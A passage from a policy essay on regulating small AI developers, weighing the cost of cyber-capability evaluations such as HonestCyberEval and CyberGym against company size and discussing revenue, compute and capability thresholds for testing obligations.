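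Mougan and colleagues apply the test to three public methods for measuring whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code containing a planted flaw. It costs little to run, and a model that fails with this much help would probably fail without it, but success proves little. BountyBench is closer to how professionals work and shows at which stage a model gets stuck, but running it requires setting up several systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and the widest variety, and seems to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three are on the frontier.

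The paper doesn't quantify any of this. There is no agreed way yet to measure how much an evaluation reveals, or to decide when two evaluations are equally informative, and the paper lists both as research problems. A regulator that used the test today would still be making a judgement, but it would have to state what it was comparing.

### One company's choice

The coding company could run a cheap public benchmark like HonestCyberEval or an expensive agentic evaluation like CyberGym. Suppose the benchmark takes one engineer a week and costs $4,000, while the agentic evaluation takes two engineers six weeks and costs $48,000. Computing adds little in this case, since AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. The agentic evaluation would take 2.3% of the company's engineering time for the year, compared with about 0.02% at a company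 with 1,000 engineers. This difference is why Mougan and colleagues want regulators to weigh the burden relative to a company's size.

Both tests are specific to hacking, and the cheap one is suitable at least as a first screen, as long as the model didn't see the flaws in training, which the company also has to check. The necessity requirement doesn't rule out either test, because the expensive one reveals more and the cheap one costs less. The choice therefore depends on balancing what each test reveals against what it costs, and the company can learn a good deal about that balance by running the cheap test first.

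Suppose the benchmark has 40 planted flaws. If the model exploits only one, it is very unlikely to break into real software unaided, and the company has a good argument for stopping there. If it exploits 30, the model isn't necessarily dangerous, but the cheap test can't rule that out, and spending $48,000 looks reasonable. If it exploits 12, the company could run the expensive method on a random sample of its tasks and add more if the answer is still unclear. Mougan and colleagues recommend this sort of escalation. They add that the precautionary principle, which is binding in EU law, is a strong reason to continue until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk.

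The larger test is also easier to justify because the company plans to let anyone download the model and couldn't recall the copies if a later test went badly.

This approach relies on the company to tell a weak model from a badly run test. Small companies have the least practice at elicitation, so a low score from one of them is weaker evidence than the same score from AISI. They also benefit from a low score, which spares them the 12 engineer-weeks that the longer test would take. The AI Office could address both problems by asking for the transcripts and occasionally rerunning the shorter test itself, which would take one of its engineers about a week.

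### Should small developers be exempt?

Cost is a strong argument for easing small developers' duties on paperwork and outside evaluators, because these take about as much effort in a small company as in a large one. The app developers' association ACT (2024) asked the drafters of the EU's Code for ready-made templates. METR (2025) has since published a framework text matched to the Code's measures, which a small company can adapt instead of paying a lawyer to write one. Cost is a weaker argument for skipping tests, since Z.ai ran CyberGym, the most expensive of the three methods, and reported the score as a measure of GLM-5's ability.

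Exemptions may also protect competition. If every developer had to employ evaluation specialists, large companies could afford it and some smaller competitors couldn't. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Large companies don't necessarily object to having heavier duties than smaller ones. OpenAI, for example, endorsed the Illinois law, which gives companies like it the heaviest duties.

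Another argument relies on the wrong comparison. According to this argument, smaller developers' models are less dangerous because they are less capable, and so add little to what a criminal could already do with a leading company's model. But leading companies filter requests, watch for misuse and ban customers, while nobody does that for a model running on a criminal's own computer. The fairer comparison is with the best model that anyone can already download.

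Open-weight models are close behind the leading models. For its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. That puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Safeguards hardly interfered with the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again.

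UK AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be smaller. The institute also warned against applying the result to other risks, such as biological weapons. It measured the lag behind models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought unusually large advances in hacking. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it was still well behind the newest leading models.

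AISI's finding shows that a company doesn't have to be at the frontier to release the kind of model that worried governments half a year earlier. Because AISI compared models, not the companies that made them, the finding doesn't show that small companies can build such models. Distillation makes it more plausible that they could, since it reduces the computing power needed to reach a given ability. California's legislature acknowledged, in the same law that exempts smaller companies, that their models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that it may then need to pass more legislation.

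### Revenue, computing power or capability

A revenue threshold identifies companies that can afford to comply, but is almost no help in judging how dangerous their models are. Computing power is a better guide, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It must prefer simple definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can check. All three criteria favour revenue and computing power.

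A fixed computing threshold can still cover too many models and miss some capable ones. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and many of those will be well behind the best by then. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's lower threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability. A distilled model, meanwhile, can stay below both thresholds and still be quite good at hacking.

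A capability threshold is based on what regulators care about, but a company has to test its model to find out whether the evaluation duties apply. Cheap public benchmarks make this much less of a problem. The Code already uses them this way. One condition for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" is that it scores no higher than a reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. Without that rule, a developer could compare each new model with the previous one, and the small differences would add up to a large one after ten releases.

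The 30-person company may have trouble using this route, which requires detailed knowledge of the reference model. The Code assumes that a company has such knowledge of its own models. To use another developer's model as the reference, the company would need everything that a full assessment requires, and downloading the weights doesn't provide all of that. The AI Office could help by publishing a short list of reference models with their scores on a few public benchmarks.

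Regulators could then combine the thresholds. Developers who train a model above a fairly low computing threshold and plan to release its weights would run a short screening test. Only those whose model beat the best downloadable one by a clear margin would have to do the longer evaluation. Most small developers would spend a week on testing, and the few that needed the longer evaluation would spend several. The rule would have to allow for chance variation in scores. It would also have to cover biology and chemistry as well as hacking, although in those fields screening results are weaker evidence of what a person could do in a laboratory.

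Public money could cover the expensive part for small companies. If five of them a year needed 12 engineer-weeks each, the work would occupy little more than one full-time engineer. The AI Office could do that work or pay a contractor, and the Code already allows it to offer such help.

State institutes can test downloadable models without the developer's cooperation, but only after release, when the developer can't take the model back. AISI, for example, planned its full tests of Kimi K3 for after the weights came out. Such tests can still warn hospitals and banks what to prepare for. If small developers are exempt from testing before release, an institute has to do that testing for them, which it can only do if they hand over the models in time.
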